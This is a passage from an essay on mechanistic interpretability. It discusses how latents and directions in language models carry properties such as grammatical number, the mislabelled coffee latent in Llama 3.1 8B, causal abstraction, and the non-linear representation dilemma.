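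**Structural correspondence.** A third family of theories compares the relations among a model's vectors with the relations among the things they represent. Suppose the vectors for singular humans, plural humans, singular objects and plural objects form a rectangle, so that the step from *woman* to *women* is the same as the step from *balloon* to *balloons*. The latent would then get its meaning from its place at one corner. But swapping singular and plural throughout leaves every distance in the rectangle unchanged, so we can't tell from the structure alone which side is plural. We also have to know which words produce which vectors.

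Solinsky and Pakhomov combine causes and effects in what they call a behaviourist framework. The prompt is the stimulus, the tokens the model produces are the behaviour, and the latents are intermediaries that "derive their meaning from the causal chains in which they participate". The framework lets researchers test a label without supposing that the model has senses or intentions. It also avoids an old problem in the philosophy of mind. If a model understood plural by having a plural latent, something would have to understand the latent. On the behaviourist account, later layers respond to the latent without anything understanding it.

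But the meaning then depends on which behaviour we examine. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured verbs, so they would have found no important effect from a latent that affects only *who* and *which*. To find out what our latent means, a researcher could remove it from *farmers* and measure both the verb and the choice between *who* and *which*. If only the verb changes, the latent means "plural" on a theory based on use, even though it is active only on nouns for humans. On a purely causal theory, the longer label would be correct whatever the result.

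### Does meaning come in discrete pieces?

Linguists have long used features to describe word meanings as well as grammar. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *enter*, which might be analysed as [+MOVE, +PATH, −CAUSE]. These features are easy to understand, and they explain why some words are similar. For example, *violinist* and *athlete* share HUMAN. But a short list of features is too coarse to separate *painter* from *violinist*, and plus and minus signs can't show that some members of a category are more typical than others.

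Psychologists often use a graded alternative. They ask people to list the properties of a thing and count how many people give each one. In one collection, 18 people wrote that a car has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive and 9 that it is fast.

Distributional models instead derive a word's vector from the contexts in which the word appears. On the holistic reading, a word's meaning lies only in its position relative to other words, and the coordinates mean nothing by themselves. Chersoni and colleagues try to connect the two approaches by learning a mapping from word vectors to people's ratings of how relevant various named features are to each word. A named property can therefore come in degrees, so whether meaning has parts is a separate question from whether those parts are all-or-nothing.

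Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, are more sceptical of discrete categories. They argue that parts of speech and similar categories emerge in language models only as approximate, continuous structures, to the extent that these help predict text. One of their examples is the verb *drive*. We say "he drove her crazy" or "he drove her bananas" but not "he drove her sad", while *make* combines with almost any adjective. They think a model learns both patterns in the same way, without a rule for one and a list of exceptions for the other.

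Subject-verb agreement is the best case for discreteness. English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet were missing", with a plural verb, even though the singular *cabinet* is closer to it than *keys*. Nastase and colleagues reply that speakers and models have learned a convention, meaning a complex statistical regularity, rather than a compact rule that extends beyond experience. I don't think the example decides between these descriptions. Invented nouns in unusual constructions would be a better test, because a rule should apply to them as reliably as to *keys*, while a convention may apply less reliably as sentences become less like the training text.

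#### Two readings at once

Ambiguous sentences offer another test, because a grammar gives a word only one role in each reading. In "After the politician signed the bill", *the bill* can be the object of *signed*, so that a comma may follow. It can also be the subject of a new clause, so that *was* may follow. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for latents in Pythia-70m that affect this choice. If $m$ is the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations and $a$ is a latent's strength, they estimated the latent's effect as roughly

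$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate is the latent's strength multiplied by the slope of $m$ with respect to that strength. To make it more accurate, they averaged the slope over several strengths between zero and $a$.

Some of the most influential latents responded to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. When Hanna and Mueller strengthened the subject latents, turned off the object latents and moved the end of the clause to *signed*, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random latents had no effect.

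Without any intervention, the ambiguous sentences activated latents for both readings. Their average strengths were between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the latents for each reading were active. A separate probe for sentence structure also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last.

This doesn't show that being a subject is a matter of degree. The strengths of the latents may reflect uncertainty between two discrete readings, just as a 60% chance of rain reflects uncertainty about whether it will rain. One could check this with a verb like *arrived*, which can't take an object. If the strengths reflect uncertainty, the object latents should be nearly inactive at *bill* in "After the politician arrived the bill".

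Hanna and Mueller also missed much of the mechanism. A score of 1 would mean that the latents they selected reproduce the model's preference on their own, but these latents scored 3.48 for sentences like this one and 0.20 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". The results show that both readings are present, but not how much weight the whole model gives to each.

#### Numbers that are only partly symbol-like

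Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a different kind of gradedness in networks that count. These networks read 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger, then have to produce one response per item. A simple program could do this by adding 1 for each item, subtracting 1 for each response and stopping at zero.

To test whether recurrent networks work like this program, the researchers looked for a rotation $Q$ that separates the count from everything else in the activation vector. They then replaced the count in one run with the count from another:

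$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Qh_{\text{target}} + D\,Qh_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates for the count. If three responses remain in the target run and seven in the source run, the network should now produce seven more.

The replacement usually worked in networks that had learned the task with several kinds of item, but it became less reliable as the numbers and the difference between the two counts grew. An ordinary computer variable would hold 17 as reliably as 3. Grant and colleagues call the networks' variables "symbol-like" because they behave partly like points on a continuum. People's judgments about numbers show similar effects. The method may explain some of the networks' drop in reliability, because small counts were more common in the data that Grant and colleagues used to find $Q$.

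The networks' variables were also not unique. Another program could count items and responses separately and stop when the counts are equal. After five items and two responses, it would store 5 and 2, while the first program would store only 3. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, they could control the same networks through the variables of either program, with success rates above 95% for one type of network. This makes sense because 5 − 2 = 3 and subtraction is linear.

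Some of the programs tested fit the network less well than others, so the method does rule some descriptions out. But a successful intervention on "the count" doesn't show that the network divides its information in only that way. The same is true of a successful intervention on "number".

### Does a carrier mean the same thing in every context?

A word's vector changes with context. Nastase and colleagues give the example of *game*, which has different vectors in a text about sports and a text about poaching. Directions could still have stable meanings, since a direction for animals could be present in the poaching vector and absent from the sports vector.

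The main reason to expect stable meanings is that a model uses the same weights for every text. If a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a given direction always makes the same contribution to the result. Nonlinear steps weaken this argument. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + c - 1),$$

where $p$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $c$ is 1 when a verb is due and 0 otherwise. When a verb is due, the output is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. At other times it is 0 for both.

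On a causal account, the direction for $p$ means "plural subject" in both contexts. A use-based theory could say that the direction means this only when a verb is expected next. It could also define the meaning as everything the direction would do in any context, which makes it stable but possibly as complicated as the rest of the model.

Labels for latents can mislead when they are based on a few kinds of sentences. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith describes latents in small Pythia models that seem to mark a noun's number in sentences with relative clauses. But across a wide range of text, many of them respond most strongly in more specific situations.

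Hanna and Mueller found that a latent's role can also depend on the task. They gave Gemma-2-2b sentences like "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?". For one type of sentence, the latents that influenced these answers had 0% overlap with those that had influenced the model's choice of the next word. For the other type, the overlap was 0.2%. Changing the earlier subject and object latents also had little effect on the answers.

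These latents may still have represented subjects and objects, since a model can contain information it doesn't use. But if what a latent represents depends on how the model uses it, a label that researchers have tested only on next-word prediction may not apply when the model answers questions.

A useful test of the latent for human plurals would compare the effect of removing it in "The women" and "Are the women". In the first, removing the latent could change the next verb. In the second, the verb has already appeared, so removing the latent could affect only later words such as *they*. If the effect on those words also fits "plural", the label describes more than the result of one verb test.

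### Is everything a model knows written in a carrier?

There is good evidence that networks represent some properties as directions. A much stronger claim is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction stands for a single concept people can understand. A long enough list of directions would then completely describe the model. Smith calls this claim the strong feature hypothesis and argues that it is probably false.

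One of his objections is that a longer list can be a worse description. A dictionary can have a single latent for "red circle" even when the model represents colour and shape separately, just as it can have one for *were* in place of separate latents for plural and past. Such latents hide the fact that the model combines any colour with any shape.

Smith also points out that some internal variables may not stand for anything in the input or output. For example, a program might count how many times it has repeated a step, and we could understand this counter only by knowing what the program does.

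Smith's more fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. A chess player knows how a knight moves. We could explain this by supposing that the player consults an internal copy of the rule. But then something has to apply that copy, and if that requires another internal rule, the explanation never ends. So a system must be able to follow some rules without consulting representations of them, which Smith, following Dennett, calls tacit representation.

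For example, Pythia-70m has latents for plural nouns and plural verbs, but it can make a verb agree with its subject without a latent for the agreement rule. Its attention heads move information about grammatical number to the right token, and its later weights turn that information into a preference for a singular or plural verb. Even if there were a direction for the rule, it would have no effect until some part of the model applied it.

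Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that uses both a neural network and a search through possible moves. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a long search gave better results for the first. Some variable must record which move it chose, but perhaps none records why that move is better, since the reason is spread over the whole search.

A defender could reply that language models have no built-in search like AlphaZero's. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he uses the example only to show that tacit representation is possible.

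A better reply is that the hypothesis is only about what a model's computations operate on. Directions would hold facts about the current text, and the weights would hold the knowledge of how to use those facts. I think this is right, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that a list of directions could describe everything the model knows.

One could also define "feature" as whatever a network uses, but then no discovery could count against the hypothesis. Even with a narrower definition, the hypothesis is hard to test. If researchers find no direction for a property that a model handles correctly, the knowledge may be tacit, or their method may have missed a direction that people find hard to interpret.

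The transformers that Grant and colleagues trained are a small test case. A recurrent network can update a running count after every item, but a transformer can pass a count from one token to the next only once per layer, so a two-layer transformer can't keep a running count of twenty items. These models learned the task anyway. When the researchers replaced the whole activation vector after the first layer with one from another sequence, the models continued as if nothing had changed in about 96% of cases, so they must have worked out what to do from the earlier tokens at each step.

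In a simplified model with one layer, each item made a contribution in one direction and each response made one in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues could control where the model stopped with 100% accuracy by adding such contributions. Some of the two-layer models also seemed to rely on the tokens' positions.

This counting still has carriers, because each token contributes a value and the model has to combine these values to compute whether to stop. But the model doesn't store a running total. Someone who looked only for one could conclude that the model doesn't keep track of quantity, even though it performs the task almost perfectly.

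### Which meanings depend on the world?

A word's grammatical number may be only its role in the language. *Scissors* is plural because it goes with *are*, *these* and *them*. A person could learn this without ever seeing a pair, because a large collection of English text contains the evidence needed. *Apple* is different because it refers to a fruit, which is something outside the text.

This is the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) begins with an example from Stevan Harnad, who described the problem for symbolic AI in 1990. A person who knows no other language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. The person could learn which words appear together, but it seems they could never learn what any word refers to.

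The vectors in a language model are less arbitrary than dictionary symbols, since words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. But this similarity only relates words to other words, and doesn't explain how any word comes to refer to something in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the central one here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. They think some language models can have it through their causal history, especially models fine-tuned with human feedback. If the feedback rewards answers for being true, a model's internal states may have their present roles partly because they matched the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model needs neither images nor a body for this kind of grounding, and that having them doesn't guarantee it.

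They don't claim that grounded models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For the distinction between properties and carriers, grounding would justify a more limited claim, that a direction stands for apples and not merely for the way people use the word *apple*.

Grammar and reference aren't completely separate. Nastase and colleagues argue that no formal criteria identify nouns, verbs or subjects in every language, so linguists have to rely partly on their typical meanings. A grammatical role may therefore not be enough to fix the content of a direction shared between languages. Number also has a meaning, since *men* normally refers to more than one man. A direction for "more than one" would need grounding, unlike a direction for "takes *are*".

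The latent for human plurals can also be read in two ways. "Plural" could be purely grammatical and "human" could just mean "goes with *who*", in which case the patterns of English might be enough to fix the latent's content. But if we say that the latent represents groups of people, we need to explain what connects it to people. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the ordinary meanings of English words to interpret the prompt. This is reasonable for describing the model's behaviour, but it doesn't solve the grounding problem, because the connection to people then comes from the English speakers who read the words.

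### What the basis claim adds

To distinguish a property from the direction that carries it, we need some account of what the direction means, because otherwise we couldn't say which property it carries. For grammatical properties, causes and effects within language may be enough to determine that meaning. A grammar can treat plural as all-or-nothing even if the network represents it by degrees, so the carrier doesn't have to be discrete. Its meaning only has to be stable across the cases we want to explain. The distinction also allows the model to have tacit knowledge.

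The claim that carriers are basis vectors requires further assumptions about meaning. Since every vector has a coordinate along each member of a basis, each coordinate must have a meaning wherever the model uses that space. There must also be a reason to prefer one list of properties over another, although Grant and colleagues could describe the same networks with two different sets of variables. And because a basis accounts for the whole of every vector, every part of an activation vector must have an interpretation.

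Even a perfect basis would describe only the activation vectors, not the knowledge in the weights, such as how to make a verb agree with its subject. The strong feature hypothesis includes the further claim that a model's carriers encode all of the model's knowledge. One can reject that claim and still accept both the basis and the distinction.

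## Does the distinction help interpretability research?

The distinction between properties and carriers is useful if it changes which experiments researchers run or what they conclude from them. One benefit is that it separates the question of which properties a model represents from the question of what carries them. For example, two separately trained models may represent the same properties along different directions.

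The distinction matters more when researchers label latents. A label such as "plural nouns" names a property, not the latent itself, so researchers need evidence that the latent carries information about that property.

### A coffee latent that responds to coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked how well such labels fit. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public sparse autoencoders for all 32 of its layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels from text samples that activated each latent. Ronge and colleagues looked at which words activated a latent and at what Llama wrote when they strengthened or weakened it.

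Some latents fitted their labels well. Latent 9463 at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made Llama complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A latent for a more grammatical property, the use of "would have" and similar expressions, fitted its label just as well. Strengthening it made Llama fill even a description of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

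Latent 30028 at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it also responded to *coffin*. Given the beginning "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", Llama normally continued with *coffin*. Strongly suppressing the latent made it write words like *casket* instead.

When a latent labeled "coffee" activates on *coffin*, either the latent represents coffee and the model has made an error, or it represents the letters *coff* and the label is wrong. The steering result suggests that the label is wrong, since Llama still wrote about a burial and left out only the word with those letters. Suppressing the latent where Llama is about to write *espresso* would be a useful further test, because that word is related to coffee but doesn't contain *coff*.

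The labelling method makes such mistakes likely. Joshi and colleagues classify automatic labels as evidence of association, because a good label predicts when a latent is active but doesn't confirm what the latent does. They also recommend stating which hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetized. For latent 30028, the word *coffin* distinguished the hypotheses.

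Other labels had similar problems. A latent for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to the exposure of a photograph, and one for Morocco responded to *morsel* and *morals*. Three latents at different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but responded to different words and affected the output differently.

Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the latent about cafés and coffee culture. Only two of the five sets activated the intended latent more strongly than the other four latents, so the differences between the labels mostly didn't match differences in what activated the latents.

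Ronge and colleagues chose these examples individually, so we can't infer from them what proportion of labels is wrong. They conclude that safety researchers should worry less about what latents represent and more about whether their effects on the output are predictable. They point out that regulators approve drugs on evidence from trials, without a complete account of how the drugs work.

Steering can have surprising effects. When the researchers slightly strengthened a tennis latent, the sport Llama named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only when they doubled the coefficient. But predicting effects also requires some account of what the latent represents. Someone who believes the label of latent 30028 won't expect that latent to change a sentence about a funeral.

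### What the distinction leaves out

The coffee case also supports the objection that researchers who start with a list of linguistic properties and look for a carrier for each one may assume the network contains them all, and settle for the nearest match. No linguist would list "contains the letters *coff*" as a property of English words, but it matters in Llama because of how the model splits text into tokens.

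A defender can reply that a property doesn't have to come from a grammar book. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable in different contexts, and they allow for concepts with no natural description in human terms. This definition keeps the distinction between property and carrier, but it loses much of the linguistic version's appeal, which was that linguists had already worked out what to look for.

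The distinction also doesn't explain how a network computes. For example, small networks that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face, where nine plus five is two) represented each number by sines and cosines of angles. Researchers tried every possible input and showed that the network's MLP in effect multiplied these values together. They knew what the inputs and outputs of this step represented, but not how a layer built from ReLUs could multiply.

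One hypothesis was that the MLP used the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with straight segments in place of the two curved squares. Later work found that it was approximating an integral of trigonometric functions instead. The properties and their carriers were the same in both accounts, and only the computation was different.

The same problem arises with agreement, because we can know the directions for plural nouns and plural verbs without knowing how the network gets from one to the other.

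### Eggs, cubes and the units of computation

Many researchers tend to define features as the basic operations or variables of the algorithm that a network implements, much like the variables someone hopes to recover from a compiled program. In practice, they often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate with sensible results. Theoretical papers often assume a set of features from the start without defining the term, for example by giving the features directly to a toy network as input.

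The definitions can disagree even about a very simple network. Imagine one that looks at images of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and names the type of object. Researchers have tested it on twenty images, and can describe what it represents in three ways:

- two features, colour and shape;
- four features, one for each type of object;
- twenty features, one for each image.

All three descriptions can account for what the network did with the twenty images. It is also easy to get from two features to four. Let $c$ be 1 for blue and −1 for red, and let $s$ be 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube. Then

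$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + s - 1)$$

is 1 for blue eggs and 0 for everything else, and similar formulas pick out the other three types.

If the network stores colour and shape separately and later layers use each, the description with two features best matches its algorithm. The sparsity penalty may still lead an autoencoder to learn four features, or even twenty if its dictionary is large enough.

The longer descriptions can still be useful. If the network treats all blue eggs alike, a researcher testing its reliability can check the four types one at a time, as programmers do when they divide inputs into cases. And some knowledge is a list of separate items, such as celebrities' birthdays, so a feature for each item may be the right description.

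The descriptions differ in what they predict about new cases. Suppose a researcher reverses the colour value while the network processes a new image of a blue egg. The description with two features predicts the answer "red egg", but the one with twenty makes no prediction because it has no entry for this image.

### Plural under three definitions

The plural latents in Pythia-70m show how much the definition matters. One responds mainly to words for people and another mainly to words for objects. The table compares three definitions, the last from Barez and colleagues.

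| A feature is... | When is there a plural feature? | What is the latent for plural words for people? |
|---|---|---|
| a unit of the network's own algorithm | when later steps use one value for the number of any noun | a feature if the network processes these nouns separately, otherwise a fragment of one |
| a variable in a causal model | when exchanging this value between sentences changes the verb as the model predicts | probably only part of what carries the variable |
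| a geometric structure that predicts a concept and affects the output related to it | when some structure tracks plural nouns and influences the verb | a feature for a narrower concept, and perhaps an incomplete one for plural |

Barez and colleagues' definition is the easiest to apply. It isn't limited to directions, so a plane or a curve can qualify, and it requires evidence from both observation and intervention. But it is so broad that all eight of the latents that respond to plural nouns and influence the verb in Pythia-70m might qualify, although their effects overlap. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure may be only one of several for the same concept. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

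Treating features as units of the algorithm is the most demanding option. It would let researchers determine whether the network uses one feature for grammatical number or several, but the clear successes so far come from toy networks, such as those trained on modular addition. Treating features as variables in a causal model is a compromise, because it still describes some of the computation and researchers can test it in full-sized language models.

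### Features as variables in a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. For example, a small causal model of subject-verb agreement has a variable $N$ for the subject's number and a variable $V$ for the verb form. The sentence determines $N$, and $V$ is plural exactly when $N$ is. If we intervene and set $N$ to plural, the model predicts a plural verb whatever the sentence is.

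Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such models to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Let $\mathcal L$ be the network and $\mathcal H$ the simpler causal model. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. For every intervention $i$ covered by the translation, the two must agree:

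$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Changing the network, running it and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the simpler model.

Researchers usually test this by exchanging values between inputs. They might take the value they believe carries $N$ in "the men near the car" and insert it into the network as it processes "the man near the car". The causal model predicts *are*. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of exchanges in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

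Neurons are rarely the right parts to exchange. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. An earlier study found no groups of neurons that behaved like these intermediate results, but the algorithm fitted after researchers rotated the activation space. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and Geiger and colleagues build this into their definition.

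### Can any algorithm fit any network?

If we allow every possible translation, the definition becomes almost empty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, we can map any network that solves a task onto any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors, and that in every layer each possible output has some vector that leads to it. The inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network needs enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

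Subject-verb agreement shows how a flexible map can give misleading results. Suppose a map turns each activation vector into one coordinate for number and others for everything else. A researcher combines the number coordinate from "the men near the car" with the remaining coordinates from "the man near the car", then reverses the map to get an activation vector. If the map is sufficiently flexible, it can be chosen so that no real sentence produces this combination. Reversing the map can then turn the combination into any vector, including one that makes the network output *are*. The exchange succeeds because of how the map was chosen, so it isn't evidence about how the network represents number.

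Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with *Juana*. Their algorithm stored only the order in which the names appeared and used it to work out the answer. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models in 100% of exchanges. It could also be fitted to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task.

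They also followed a 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem doesn't apply to them. Geiger and colleagues note that nobody had found a variable with a nonlinear carrier in a pretrained large language model. But this is weak evidence that carriers are linear, because nearly all the searches they cite assumed it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear carriers, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps may also have learned part of the task, since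 they sometimes scored higher on it than the model did.

A better reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on other data. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

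But the new cases have to differ enough from those used to fit the map, because the flexible maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names even in untrained models. For grammatical number, a researcher could fit the map on *men* and *dogs*, test it on *farmers* and *balloons*, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model.

The claim that a direction carries the information "plural" has the same problem. Like any claim about usable information, it depends on how complex the mechanism that reads the information is allowed to be.

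### One true set of features, or several?

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there must be a single correct way to divide up a network, although researchers often describe their goal as finding its true features. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one event when they study a circuit, and as the opening and closing of ion channels when they study the cell. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on the biologist's purpose.

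On this view, feature splitting isn't automatically a failure. A dictionary with one plural latent may be better for changing a model's verbs, while one with separate plural latents for people and objects may be better for explaining why the model makes more mistakes with some nouns than others. Williams and colleagues would judge each dictionary by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

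Those who look for one true set can answer, correctly, that a trained network has fixed weights and does one particular computation on each input. But one computation can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, as the eggs and cubes show. The search for a single set is most reasonable at a fixed level, where there are facts to discover, such as whether the same weights in Pythia-70m read number from *citizens* and *balloons*.

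Pluralism also doesn't make every description acceptable. The label "references to coffee" makes a wrong prediction about *coffin*, whatever the researcher's purpose. A flexible map that fails on new names is a poor description of how the model handles names.

Deciding what counts as a mistake by the language model is harder. A causal model with a special rule for clauses like "The boys that the mother" would fit Pythia-70m better than simple agreement does, but it would also count the network's wrong verbs as correct.

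Geiger and colleagues observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate causal model to a more accurate one. They suggest we might do so because the simpler model predicts better in general, or because the larger system treats the output as an error and tends to correct it.

Linguistic categories can be useful to researchers whether or not they are found in the network. Researchers can use a grammar as a simple standard for the model's behaviour, and the places where the two differ are worth investigating. We can say that Pythia-70m gets a verb wrong without assuming that its internal categories are those of English grammar.

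### What a claim about representation should state

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they have in mind, and the explanations their evidence can't tell apart. For the claim that a model represents property P, this means specifying six things, illustrated here with latent 30028.

- **Property:** the exact condition, and the similar conditions that the tests have ruled out. Here the property seems to be the letters *coff*, not coffee.
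- **Carrier:** the neuron, direction, subspace or curve, and whether it is the only one known. Here it is one latent in a particular dictionary, and many other latents in the model respond to coffee.
- **Location:** the model, the layer and the tokens. This latent belongs to layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, and a latent with the same label at layer 6 behaves differently.
- **Reader:** the method that recovers the property, how complicated it may be, and which part of the model uses the same information, if anyone knows. The autoencoder's encoder reads this latent from the activation vector, but the part of Llama that uses it is unknown.
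- **Intervention:** what the researchers changed, by how much, and what happened to the output compared with a suitable control. With a coefficient of −20, Llama wrote *casket* and similar words in place of *coffin*.
- **Failures:** cases where the carrier is active without the property or inactive despite it, and interventions that had no effect or the wrong one. If the label is "references to coffee", the first failure to report is *coffin*.
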